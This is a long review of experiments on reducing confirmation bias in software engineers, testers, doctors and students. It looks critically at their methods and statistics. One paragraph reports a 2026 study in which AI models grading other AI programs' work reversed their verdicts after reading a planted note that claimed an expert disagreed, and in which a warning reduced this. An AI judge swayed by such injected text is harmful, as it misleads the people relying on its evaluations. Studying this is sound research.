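A warning might work better at the moment when someone is about to act on the bias, such as when choosing a search result. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* that people word their searches to fit what they already believe. Someone who types "is chemotherapy dangerous?" will mostly get pages about its dangers, and someone who finds a result that contradicts a belief may search again until a more welcome one turns up.

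A search engine could label results that agree with the user, warning that they may reinforce an existing opinion. It could also hide those results behind the label, so that the user has to click to see them. A designer might easily introduce both at once, but they are different treatments. The label gives people a reason to choose differently, while hiding a result makes it more trouble to choose and could work even on someone who never reads the label.

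Suppose users normally open 10 results each that agree with their views, but only 6 when a label covers those results. To separate the effects of the label and the hiding, researchers would need to randomly assign users to four groups, with the label alone, hiding alone, both and neither. If users open 9 results with the label alone and 6 with hiding alone, then hiding caused nearly all of the drop. That would mean the extra effort of uncovering results put users off, and hiding would also steer them away from any other result a designer chose to cover, including an accurate one.

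The number of clicks on disagreeing results matters too, because a selective-exposure score can fall without users reading more from the other side. If users who opened 10 agreeing and 4 disagreeing results now open 6 and 4, their score falls from 6 to 2 only because they opened fewer agreeing results.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues instead recommend that chatbots flag well-supported information that goes against the user's beliefs. This would draw attention to what the user is missing, but the chatbot would have to judge both what the user believes and what the evidence supports.

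### Warning overconfident people

Borowa and her colleagues based their proposal to warn overconfident people on only two participants, the student who had read Kahneman's book and the chief technology officer. Research cited by Lopez-Lopez and colleagues provides a better argument for it. In that research, certainty about their own expertise or judgement made people more prone to confirmation bias, so lowering unjustified confidence might reduce the bias.

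Getting such people to listen is difficult because they can dismiss a general warning as meant for someone else, and the most confident people are probably the most likely to do so. Evidence about their own mistakes is harder to dismiss, and two experiments used something similar.

In *The Higher You Think of Yourself, the Harder You Fall*, Secară and Opre gave 395 people tests of general knowledge and working memory, and asked after each question how confident they were. One group then learned how many answers they had got wrong, while the control group learned only how long they had taken. The subtitle describes overconfidence as "mutable". In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories*, researchers asked 1,026 Americans which political party they supported and showed some of them their own bias before they read true and false political news.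 Those people later reported fewer false memories.

Neither experiment tested what the software researchers proposed. The first concerned confidence in memory and belief in fake news, and the second gave feedback without singling out overconfident people. A third approach is closer to an ordinary warning. In two trials, Mikey Biddlestone and his colleagues gave some participants a written message about errors of thinking, including overconfidence. The message made them more resistant to misinformation, according to PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*. It went to both confident and unconfident people, so the result doesn't support targeting the overconfident.

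A proper trial would first identify overconfident participants by comparing how sure they are with how often they are right. An architect who is 90% sure and right nine times out of ten is confident but not overconfident. The researchers would then randomly give the warning to half of the overconfident participants and half of the rest, and measure how one-sidedly everyone searched for or judged evidence. If the proposal is right, the warning should help the overconfident participants more. The unwarned group is essential because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, even without a warning.

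### What a warning can cost

A warning can also make people ignore information that would have helped them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured this in language models that grade the work of other AI programs and can run code and inspect files to check it. The researchers added a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the model's. With one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note reversed 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of incorrect ones. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the model should reach its own conclusion cut the harmful reversals to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. The warning prevented more helpful reversals than harmful ones in percentage points (18 against 13), but a smaller share of them (60% against 72%). Three other light measures, such as making the model cite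 evidence for each requirement, prevented fewer harmful reversals. No measure removed the effect, and the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it might work less well elsewhere.

The value of the warning depends on how often the model would have been right on its own. If it was right 80% of the time, the note would lower its accuracy to about 72%, and the warning would raise it back to about 78%. Removing the note would work better than the warning in that case, because the first model would stay at 80%. If the model was right less than 58% of the time, the warning would do more harm than good, because there would be more mistakes for the note to correct. Some of the good the note did was luck, since only about a third of the helpful reversals came from the model investigating better.

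People differ from language models, and deferring to someone else's verdict differs from clinging to one's own, but warning people about their first impressions has a similar drawback, because those impressions are often right. An experienced doctor may lose more by distrusting them than a student would. A trial can detect this only if it includes cases in which the original belief was correct, as Bishop and his colleagues did by mixing reasonable arguments in with the bad ones. Siebert and Siebert showed people only a false study, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the same explanation would also have led people to reject a true one.

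## Studies of breaking routine

The architecture researchers took the idea of interrupting routine from work on software testers. Testers are supposed to find where a program fails, but in experiments in the 1990s, Barbee Teasley and her colleagues found that testers were four times as likely to choose tests that make a program run as tests that might break it.

According to Borowa and colleagues, a 2010 study found more confirmation bias in active testers than in former testers or trained students, and attributed the difference to habits formed by routine tasks. The original results are much weaker than this summary suggests.

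### Six active developers and eight former ones

Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, tested 36 developers and testers at a large European telecommunications company and 28 computer engineering graduate students at Bogazici University in Istanbul. All 64 took Wason's number puzzle and 22 versions of his card puzzle, some abstract, some about everyday life and some about software.

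The comparison between active and former software workers involved only 14 of the students, those with at least two and a half years' experience in the industry. Six were still writing software, for robots that compete in RoboCup, an international contest. The other eight mostly did research. The six "active testers" were therefore doing work very different from a testing department's routine.

The table shows most of the measures on which Calikli and Bener compared them.

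| Measure | Active | Former | Who did better | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sets that broke the person's own idea, for each set that fitted it | 0.92 | 1.52 | Former | 0.45 |
| How often people repeated or reworded a reason | 1.10 | 0.44 | Former | 0.39 |
| Rules announced, including the right one | 1.2 | 2.1 | Active | 0.69 |
| How often people announced a new rule without testing any numbers first | 0 | 0.22 | Active | 0.051 |
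| Score on abstract card puzzles (out of 1) | 0.59 | 0.53 | Active | 0.58 |
| Score on everyday card puzzles | 0.86 | 0.87 | Neither | 0.36 |
| Score on software card puzzles | 0.84 | 0.77 | Active | 0.34 |

(The averages for the former group work out only if it had nine members, so one of the numbers in the paper is probably wrong.)

None of the 11 measures differed significantly. The two that came closest, both about announcing rules without testing them, favoured the active group. Calikli and Bener based their conclusion on a different analysis, which sorted people into "falsifiers", who tended to turn over cards that could break a rule, and "verifiers", who tended to turn over cards that fitted it. The former group had a larger share of falsifiers and a smaller share of verifiers. But the 14 students included only nine falsifiers and three verifiers, so the difference depends on a few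 people, and Calikli and Bener reported no significance test for it.

Calikli and Bener also dropped the six active students and compared the remaining 22 with the telecom employees. The students did better, but they differed from the employees in much more than whether they still worked in the industry. They had taken courses in theoretical computer science, while the employees had only undergraduate degrees and, as Calikli and Bener point out, were always rushing to finish the next release. The six active students averaged 0.59 on the abstract card puzzles, about the same as the other students, while the groups of employees averaged between 0.13 and 0.33. This suggests that active software work doesn't explain the employees' lower scores.

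From this, Calikli and Bener concluded that companies should treat testers like jet pilots and give them some time off from their regular routine. They wanted a remedy because, among the company's developers, scores on the bias tests accounted for about 42% of the variation in how many of their files were defective. That figure is also shaky, since the analysis compared 124 groups of developers drawn from only 17 people, so the same person's scores counted many times.

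### Why a comparison of groups can't settle it

Even a large difference between active and former testers would not have shown that changing tasks helps. People who leave a software job for a university have chosen to go and been selected by the university, so they may have reasoned better about abstract puzzles while they were still in the job. They then work daily with proofs and hypotheses, which might reduce bias even in someone who kept programming full-time. A tester whose manager assigns her to write user manuals for a month has not been selected in this way and does not receive this training.

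Calikli and Bener (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, later tested 174 people, 156 of them software engineers from seven companies in Turkey and Canada. The other 18 were doctoral students who had left the industry after working in it for at least two years. Each person received a single bias score that combined 17 measures from the same two puzzles.

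The doctoral students were less biased than everyone else, though the difference accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people. (The paper prints this as 0.84, apparently a misplaced decimal point, since its figures give 0.084.) Because only the doctoral students had left the industry, the study cannot separate the effect of leaving from the effect of research training. Calikli and Bener credited the training and recommended that companies improve their engineers' logical reasoning. Their conclusions no longer mentioned time off from routine.

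Two other results count against routine as the cause. Testers, who arguably have the most repetitive job, were not significantly more biased than developers or analysts, and neither study found more bias in people with more years in the industry. If routine work made people look for confirmation, more years of it should increase the bias, unless the effect appears quickly and then stops growing.

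### What makes testers look for confirming cases

Iflaah Salman and her colleagues measured confirmation bias through the software tests people write, rather than with Wason's puzzles. For example, a program's specification, the document that describes what it should do, might say that a phone number field accepts digits. A test that enters digits is consistent with the specification, while a test that enters a plus sign, for an international call, goes beyond it. The more a tester favours consistent tests, the more confirmation bias they show.

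In their first experiment, in Oulu, Finland, 42 master's students wrote tests for a music application. Half had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time, and half had an hour. Both groups wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones. The group with more time wrote 23 more tests, but 21 of those were consistent. Six of its 21 members stopped before the hour was up. They seem to have run out of ideas, which fits the view that people confirm because they can't think of a way to falsify.

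That experiment found no significant effect of time pressure. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, then ran three replications and pooled them with the original. Time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias in the pooled data, but results varied from site to site, and the researchers could not find out why. The pooled result deserves more weight than the first one, since the first experiment's 42 participants were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

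Research on time pressure outside software is also mixed. Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag gave criminal investigators witness statements that supported or contradicted the main theory of a case, and investigators under time pressure stuck more to their initial beliefs. But in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images with the help of an AI program. They were more inclined to follow the program when its mistake matched their own, and time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency. The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to continue a troubled project when time was short. In another experiment, people choosing software to buy searched for information best when they had little time and also had to write down their reasons.

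For *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman's team interviewed 12 testers and identified 20 factors that lead them either to confirm that a program works or to try to break it. The two main themes were experience and time. The testers said experience made them more likely to try to break a program, the opposite of what the routine explanation predicts. But interviews record only what people believe about their own habits, and few people would say that experience had made them worse at their job.

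Easing deadlines might therefore help somewhat, but it isn't the same as giving people a change. Salman and her colleagues suggest having automatic tools run the consistent tests while people concentrate on the inconsistent ones, but they did not test this. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), Mohanani, Salman and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on 37 biases and found little research on how to reduce any of them. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, a 2025 paper, still describes a lack of remedies for testers.

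### Three kinds of interruption

"Interrupting routine" could mean pausing before a decision, such as when a doctor reconsiders before writing down a diagnosis. It could also mean a prompt that makes a task harder, so that people can't do it out of habit, or a lasting change of duties, which is what Calikli and Bener had in mind. The trials of pauses described below measured whether doctors reached the right diagnosis, not whether they had looked for confirming evidence. Researchers have tested whether a harder task affects confirmation bias itself, using text that is difficult to read. None of these studies tested a change of duties.

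### Slowing doctors down

Many writers on medical error assume that doctors make errors by deciding too fast. Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues tested this with 204 residents (doctors training in a specialty), who each diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. In 2010 the researchers told 96 residents to be as quick as they could without making mistakes, and in 2011 they told the other 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% of the diagnoses right, while the careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right.

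The two groups took part in different years, so the comparison was not randomised. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, repeated it with random assignment, using 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians. Those who had to go slowly spent 73 seconds on each case, compared with 55 for those who had to hurry, and were no more accurate. Experience did matter, as the emergency physicians were quicker than the residents and got 71% of the cases right, compared with 43%.

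An instruction to be careful is vague, so a planned second look might be a fairer test of pausing. Hospitals that use a "diagnostic time-out" ask doctors to stop at a set point and consider what else the illness could be. Sandra Monteiro, who led the 2015 experiment, tested something similar with 47 residents, who diagnosed 16 cases and could then review each one and change their answer. They changed only 8% of their diagnoses, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, a statistically significant but tiny gain. Nobody told the residents what to think about during the review, and a more structured version, in which they list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, might do better.

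Training in cognitive forcing tries to make people pause without being reminded. Students learn rules such as always looking for a second injury after finding the first. In a trial that Jonathan Sherbino and his colleagues reported in 2014, 145 medical students had the training and 46 did not, and the trained students made no fewer diagnostic errors. The test cases were designed to catch two errors: stopping the search after one diagnosis, and favouring a disease because a similar case comes easily to mind. Neither is quite confirmation bias, but the first is related, since a doctor who has stopped searching won't find evidence against the initial diagnosis.

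### Interrupting doctors at work

Experiments so far give little evidence that interruptions do harm or that they help. Researchers who study interruptions in hospitals usually fear harm, while the proposal for architects rests on the hope that interruptions help.

In the 2015 experiment, Monteiro and colleagues interrupted some of the cases with sights and sounds. The interruptions added about eight seconds to a case and made no difference to accuracy. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three further experiments. In the first, 42 residents in internal medicine diagnosed cases based on real patients, and some had to stop halfway to solve anagrams and find hidden words. The interrupted residents averaged 0.88 for accuracy and the others 0.91. A second experiment, with 78 participants, used medical interruptions, and a third, with 30, added time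 pressure. Neither showed an effect on accuracy. An experiment with 42 people could detect only a fairly large effect, so the three experiments are more convincing together than separately.

Studies of working doctors are more worrying. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, a review, cites a study in which radiology residents were 12% more likely to have made errors in their reports after being interrupted. Busy shifts could explain this, since they bring both more phone calls and more tired doctors. But the review also reports that people fail to return to their original task after 13 to 18% of interruptions. Laboratory experiments may miss this effect, because the unfinished case is presumably still on the screen when participants finish the anagrams.

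### Why accuracy is a blunt measure

Pauses may still reduce confirmation bias despite these results, because doctors get diagnoses wrong for many other reasons, including not knowing the disease. If one in 20 of the residents' errors came from confirmation bias and a pause prevented all of those, accuracy would rise from 45% to about 48%, a gain that a study of 200 people could easily miss.

The written cases also left little room for the bias to appear. Everyone received the patient's history, examination and test results, so nobody could choose to ask only about coughing and fever. The experiments therefore almost entirely excluded one-sided search, the largest form of the bias that Teovanović and Berthet measured. Martínez and Martínez suggest interactive cases, in which doctors request the information they want. Researchers could then see whether doctors who pause order different tests,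 even when their final diagnosis stays the same.

Still, it is hard to see why a pause by itself would change the tests a doctor orders. It gives her time to think of another disease, but the students in Oulu had an extra half hour and used it mostly to write more of the same tests. For the residents, too, extra time helped only if they already knew something they had overlooked. Norman's residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right, which suggests they already slowed down when a case was difficult.

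### Text that is hard to read

In 2013, Ivan Hernandez and Jesse Preston tested whether interrupting people's usual way of reading reduces confirmation bias itself. They proposed that people read clearly printed arguments quickly and shallowly, picking out what fits their existing view, and that hard-to-read text would make them slow down and take in the other side.

In one study, people with existing political views read an argument on a contested issue. In a second, people read a psychologist's description of a defendant that made him look good or bad, and then read about his court case. The researchers used the description to create a first impression, so they could tell which way each reader was leaning. In both studies, people who read the main text in a hard-to-read format ended up with less extreme opinions than people who read it in clear print.

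The benefit disappeared when people were also short of time or had something else to keep in mind. Hernandez and Preston took this as support for their explanation, because careful reading needs spare attention. It also seriously limits practical use, since software teams and emergency departments usually work under time pressure. The studies measured something closest to biased assimilation, so they provide little evidence about how people search for information.

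The explanation came from a well-known 2007 experiment, but later research has undermined it. Adam Alter and his colleagues gave 40 students three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear print, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint, small font.

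In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and their colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, which together involved more than 7,000 people. They found that the difficult font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved, and they found no particular group or setting in which it helped. It made people slightly slower, but there was little sign that they thought more carefully. Similarly, the residents who spent 20 seconds longer on each case were no more accurate.

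These replications used arithmetic puzzles, so they don't directly contradict the finding about political and legal opinions. Hard-to-read text might moderate opinions for another reason, for example because people take in less of the argument and so react to it less strongly. That would reduce the measured bias without making anyone fairer. A good replication would also test how much readers remembered from each side, and would need far more participants than such studies usually have.

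### A lasting change of duties

The evidence on changing duties is still the comparison of six active students with eight former developers. The architecture experiment, perhaps unintentionally, provides some evidence on shorter breaks. Its untrained participants had an hour off and a meal and still averaged 10.5 biased statements. Nobody went without a break, so the hour away from the system may have reduced the bias, but it did not eliminate it.

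A proper trial would be easy to design but expensive to run. A company could randomly assign half of its testers to other work for a month while the rest carried on as usual. Everyone would then write tests for two programs, one they had worked on before and one new to all of them, and the researchers would count the tests that went beyond the specification. If a rest from routine testing helps, the testers who had been away should write more of these tests for both programs. If they write more only for the old program, the more likely explanation is that the month away loosened their attachment to it, and the company could get the same benefit by having testers swap programs.

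## Learning from errors and past failures

The architecture researchers also suggested that architects discuss their bad experiences. Trainers use failure in at least three ways: they tell people which of their own answers were biased, have them study a disaster in another organisation, or ask a team to discuss a project of its own that went wrong. A test question usually has a known answer and a famous accident a known cause, but a team can argue for years about why its project failed. Its members also have reputations to protect, unlike a class studying someone else's accident. Good classroom results therefore don't show that a company will become less biased by discussing its own failures.

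### The Carter Racing case

Two of the most relevant experiments use the same teaching case, Carter Racing. Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote it in 1988 and based it on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Their *Speed Ventures* (2021) retells the story under a new name.

BJ James, who owns a racing team with a sibling, has an hour to decide whether to enter a nationally televised race. The car's engine has failed in seven of the season's 24 races, and nobody knows why. If the team withdraws, it will get back only half of its $15,000 entry fee and must return $25,000 to a tyre company, which would leave it about $42,500 in debt. If the car finishes in the top five, as it has in half of its races, the team can expect a sponsorship worth $1 million a year. If the engine fails again, the team would lose that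 deal and a $500,000 oil contract.

Pat, the engine mechanic, suspects that cold weather is damaging the gasket that seals the gap between two parts of the engine, because those parts expand at different rates as they warm up. Robin, the chief mechanic, disagrees and sends BJ a chart showing the temperature at each race in which a gasket failed. The failures occurred in warm weather as well as cold, so Robin concludes that temperature isn't the problem. The coldest race so far was at 53°F, and this morning it is 40°F.

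Robin's chart leaves out the 17 races in which no gasket failed. Without them, BJ can't compare how often gaskets fail in cold and warm weather. Failures across the whole temperature range would be reassuring if the team had raced equally often at every temperature, but alarming if it had raced in the cold only a few times and a gasket had failed each time.

On some space shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The night before that launch, managers compared the temperatures of only those flights. The table adds the flights without ring damage, using figures from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

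| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights with damaged rings | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Someone who looks only at the damaged flights finds four cold ones and three warm ones, and sees no clear pattern. But the four coldest of all 24 flights were damaged, and the chance of that would be about one in 300 if temperature had made no difference. Brittain and Sitkin gave their racing team the same totals, with 24 races and seven failures.

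In the second part of the case, BJ phones Pat to ask for more information. Pat answers that the car is ready, that a new way of fitting the gasket has worked for two races, and that the sponsor's coveralls have arrived. BJ doesn't ask for the temperatures of the other 17 races. BJ also objects to Pat's theory because a gasket once failed at 75°F, but that failure shows only that cold isn't the sole cause.

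The case is simpler than the real decision. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, engineers at the company that made the boosters had been discussing the seals' problems in cold weather for years. The night before the launch, they warned that the cold could cause a disaster, but managers at the company and at NASA rejected calls for a delay. Learning to ask for the missing races is useful, but it would not have helped an engineer whose managers had already overruled him.

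### A hidden test for business students

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used the case as a test in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. HEC Paris, a business school, offered graduate students a free session with the detective game *Missing*, and all but two of 318 volunteered. They chose from sessions spread over 20 days and played for 80 to 100 minutes. Separately, a different faculty member assigned a version of the case, unannounced, in one of their regular courses. Some students had already played the game by then and others had not.

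The researchers altered the case so that students could not find the solution online. They gave students the data that BJ lacks, but split it between two graphs, one of races with engine failures and the other of races without. The graphs had different vertical scales, so only a student who compared them carefully would see how dangerous it was to race.

The researchers excluded 26 students who might have known the case, which left 290. Of the 108 who had not yet played the training game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played it. Training thus lowered the share who chose to race by 13.4 percentage points.

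Published accounts give two figures for this result. In the manuscript that the researchers deposited with a university library, trained students were 29% less likely to choose to race. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* repeats that figure, as do Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) in *Rewiring decision-making*. The abstract on the journal's page, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, now gives 19%. The manuscript's results support 19%, since the gap of 13.4 percentage points is 19% of 72.2%. The 29% is probably a slip, since it differs from 19% by one digit and doesn't match the change in the odds of racing, which fell by 45%.

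By a standard conversion, the game's effect on the decision was about 0.33 standard deviations. Most of the students also filled in questionnaires on the bias blind spot and attribution error straight after the case, and the trained students did better on these by 0.53 and 0.63 standard deviations. The effect was smaller on the hidden test of confirmation bias than on the openly labelled tests of the other two biases, though this may partly be because a single yes-or-no decision is a crude measure.

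### Did the game cause the difference?

The researchers did not assign students to dates at random. Better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of how readily people question a tempting answer. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for those scores, grades, work experience and command of English.

They also compared only students who had played shortly before or shortly after the case, assuming these students would be similar. If early sign-ups had been better decision-makers, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened. Among those who played within three days either side, 48% of trained students and 73% of untrained ones chose to race. Within one day, the figures were 50% and 86%. The published statistics imply that the one-day comparison included only 14 untrained students, 12 of whom chose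 to race, so the size of that gap is unreliable. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that early sign-ups explain the result.

The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Of the students who had played no more than 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days before. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups and took this as a sign that the training had not worn off. But the second group had only 57 students, and its 9-point gap from the untrained students could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). These students must also have taken the case after the last gaming session, when their classmates had already had the chance to play, so almost nobody in the same class could serve as an untrained comparison.

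A harder problem is that the right answer in this case, withdrawing from the race, is also the cautious one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever they chose. If the game had only made them more cautious, more of them would have withdrawn even if the data had favoured racing. Critics of debiasing worry about this kind of overcorrection. In their 2024 article, Sellier and colleagues reply that trained students more often chose the better option, but students who had only become more cautious would have done the same. Trained students also gave fewer arguments for racing in their written justifications, which fits both reduced bias and general caution.

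A second version of the case could show whether the game made students better at testing their beliefs or made them wary. In it, the engine would have run well on cold days and failed on warm ones, so a careful reader would choose to race. Trained students should race more often than untrained ones if they had become better at testing their beliefs, and less often if they had become wary.

The researchers say their finding comes from a single field experiment and needs repeating in other settings. Even so, it is among the best evidence that training to reduce confirmation bias can affect a decision when nobody has mentioned bias, although most of the trained students still chose to race.

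### Using the case to teach

Heerma van Voss and colleagues used the Carter Racing case for training instead of as the test. The lecture and the case together took about 40 minutes. The participants were 71 national risk analysts and 118 master's students.

Both groups improved, but after the session analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions, and students to more than 45%. The researchers gave half of each group one set of questions first and the other half the other set, so an easier second test can't explain the improvement. However, the improvement could have come from practice, since the study had no untrained group. The study also can't separate the effect of the case from that of the lecture.

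Almost half of the analysts said they already knew about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students. Those who said they did had scores that were not significantly different at the start. This is one more sign that knowing about a bias does little to prevent it, although the knowledge was self-reported.

Learners may take away a narrower lesson than "look for evidence against your view". The Carter Racing case teaches a statistical rule, which is to compare the times something went wrong with the times it didn't. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, an experiment with 154 Hungarian students, some of the trained students learned to spot the same error in different stories. Four weeks later, these students had improved only on tasks that depended on statistical principles. The training covered ten biases. Confirmation bias was not one of them, but covariation detection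 was, which means judging whether two things go together, such as cold weather and broken gaskets. A case may therefore work well for teaching a rule like this one but poorly for changing how people treat evidence in an argument they care about.

### Feedback on one's own answers

People get little feedback on their biases in ordinary life. Ghassani Swaryandini, who led the 2025 review of educational trials, says in the University of Queensland article that people tend to remember the times they were right because nobody tells them about the times they were wrong. Siebert and Siebert cite an older argument that decision-makers may not recognise their own fallibility until they face it personally.

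The game *Missing* gives players personal feedback. Over three levels, they make eight decisions that invite confirmation bias. After each level, a review shows them how they could have avoided the bias in each decision, and then they work through practice problems.

In one kind of problem in the game, a cake turned out well when the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the player has to test whether the honey was responsible. Many people would want to bake with honey again. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour. If the cake is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason.

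Sellier and colleagues think that personal feedback and practice explain the game's large effects. This is plausible, since videos that lacked both did worse. But a game and a video differ in many other ways, including how long they last and how well they hold attention. In 2024, the researchers' list of possible explanations included the appeal of games and teaching a general principle before giving practice on varied problems. Testing the game without personal scores, but otherwise unchanged, would show how much the feedback matters.

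This sort of feedback also needs a right answer. The cake problem has one because only one of the possible tests isolates the honey, but an architect's decision to defend an old design is harder to mark. In the architects' workshop, the feedback came from a researcher judging a fictional design problem. A company giving its staff personal feedback on real decisions would need someone to decide which ones were biased, and the architects' study showed how much that depends on the judge's opinion of the design.

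### Guided reflection in medicine

Medical teachers combine feedback with guided reflection, a structured second look at a judgement. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had doctors read a written case and give the most likely diagnosis. The doctors then listed the findings that supported it, the findings that counted against it, and the expected findings that were absent. They did the same for each alternative diagnosis, rated how likely each was, and picked out the findings that best distinguished the diseases.

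A doctor who suspects pneumonia would find the first list easy, since she has just been asking about coughing and fever. The third list should help most against confirmation bias, because it makes her notice what is missing, such as abnormal sounds in the lungs. A diagnostic time-out gives her time to do this but doesn't prompt her to.

Mamede and colleagues tested whether doing the exercise once would later protect doctors from availability bias, the tendency to favour a possibility because examples of it come easily to mind. Some of the 91 residents in Brazil who took part did the exercise on diseases that cause jaundice, and the others on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. The residents then compared their lists with those of four experts and underlined the distinguishing findings they had missed. The session took two hours.

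A week later, in what they thought was a separate study, the residents read a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three involved jaundice and resembled hepatitis, and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but none of the patients had either disease. Residents who had just read the hepatitis case were therefore at risk of wrongly diagnosing hepatitis in the three jaundice cases.

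On the three misleading cases, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases averaged 0.40 out of 1 and gave the misleading diagnosis half as often as those who had studied the other group, who averaged 0.24. On the other three cases, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (0.36 and 0.41).

The residents who were misled had done the same exercise a week earlier on other diseases. Listing evidence against their own diagnoses and seeing what they had missed did not protect them. As the researchers had predicted, the protection came from medical knowledge, not from a general habit of questioning oneself. They chose the word "immunise" partly because a vaccine works only against particular diseases. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for confirmation bias, but one session of reflection seems unlikely to give doctors a habit they apply to everything.

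Guided reflection looks more promising when doctors use it on the case they are deciding. In 2016, Kathryn Lambe and her colleagues reviewed 28 studies of methods for improving diagnostic reasoning and found, based on five studies, that guided reflection was the most consistently successful. Most participants were early in their careers. Nearly all such studies measure diagnostic accuracy, so they don't show whether reflection worked by reducing confirmation bias or by giving doctors a chance to remember something.

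### Discussing one's own failures

In an after-event review, or debrief, people go over what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what they would do differently. Armies have used such reviews for decades, as have hospitals and airlines more recently. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples of teams and individuals and found that those who held reviews performed better than those who didn't, by about 0.67 standard deviations. That is a large gain for an inexpensive method, but the studies measured task performance rather than how fairly people treated evidence.

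In a 2005 experiment by Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi, soldiers on a navigation course held reviews after each day's exercise. Those who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. Robin's chart suggests one possible reason. A team that discusses only failed projects is like someone who sees the races with broken gaskets but not the other 17. It may blame a decision that it also made in most of the projects that went well.

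In the architects' study, the researchers suspected that practitioners were dismissing options that had once failed them. Their evidence came from a single pair, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is real, spending an hour recalling failures could make people more biased by bringing their worst memories to mind just before they choose.

Suppose an architect remembers two projects that failed with a certain database and will not use it again. The company used this database in 20 projects, of which two failed, and a rival database in 30 projects, of which six failed. The failure rates are 10% and 20%, so the architect is avoiding the safer choice. Discussing only the two failures would probably reinforce the mistake. Starting with all 50 projects could correct it, as long as the company knows how each one turned out and the projects were of similar difficulty.

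Reviewers also know the outcome, which can make the warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time. They need to feel safe enough to speak, unlike the colleagues who hid their technical debt in the earlier interviews. If people felt ashamed and afraid during a review, they would get more practice at defending themselves.

Borowa and colleagues did not test their proposal, and the trials closest to it each leave out an essential part. The business students and risk analysts worked on an invented racing team, the players of *Missing* got feedback on decisions in a game, and Ellis and Davidi's soldiers reviewed their own errors but did not take a test of confirmation bias.

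Researchers could run the missing test with the architecture team's own method. They could pair people who work on the same system and randomly assign one to review past failures and the other to review both failures and successes. Each would then look for faults in the current system while a researcher recorded them, as in 2025. Coders who did not know who had done which review would count the biased objections to new solutions. If recalling failures alone makes people dismiss options unfairly, those who reviewed only failures should make more of these objections. A third group that reviewed nothing would show whether either kind of review is better than none.

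## Experiments on arguing against one's own view

The consider-the-opposite technique requires people to work out how their initial view could be wrong, which taking a break, hearing a warning or talking about an old failure does not. Psychologists have tested it since the 1980s, and police forces and intelligence agencies have built procedures around the same idea. In the experiments, arguing against a view often changed which evidence people asked for or wrote down, but less often changed what they concluded.

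### An instruction to be fair

Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, who had worked on the 1979 death-penalty experiment, later looked for a remedy with Preston. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite. When reading a study, the second group had to ask at each step whether they would have rated it the same way if it had supported the other side. The researchers also tried replacing the instruction with materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did.

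Participants often try to do what they think researchers want, and a request for fairness makes that plain. If the improvement had come from a wish to please, asking participants to be fair should have worked at least as well as asking them to argue against their own view.

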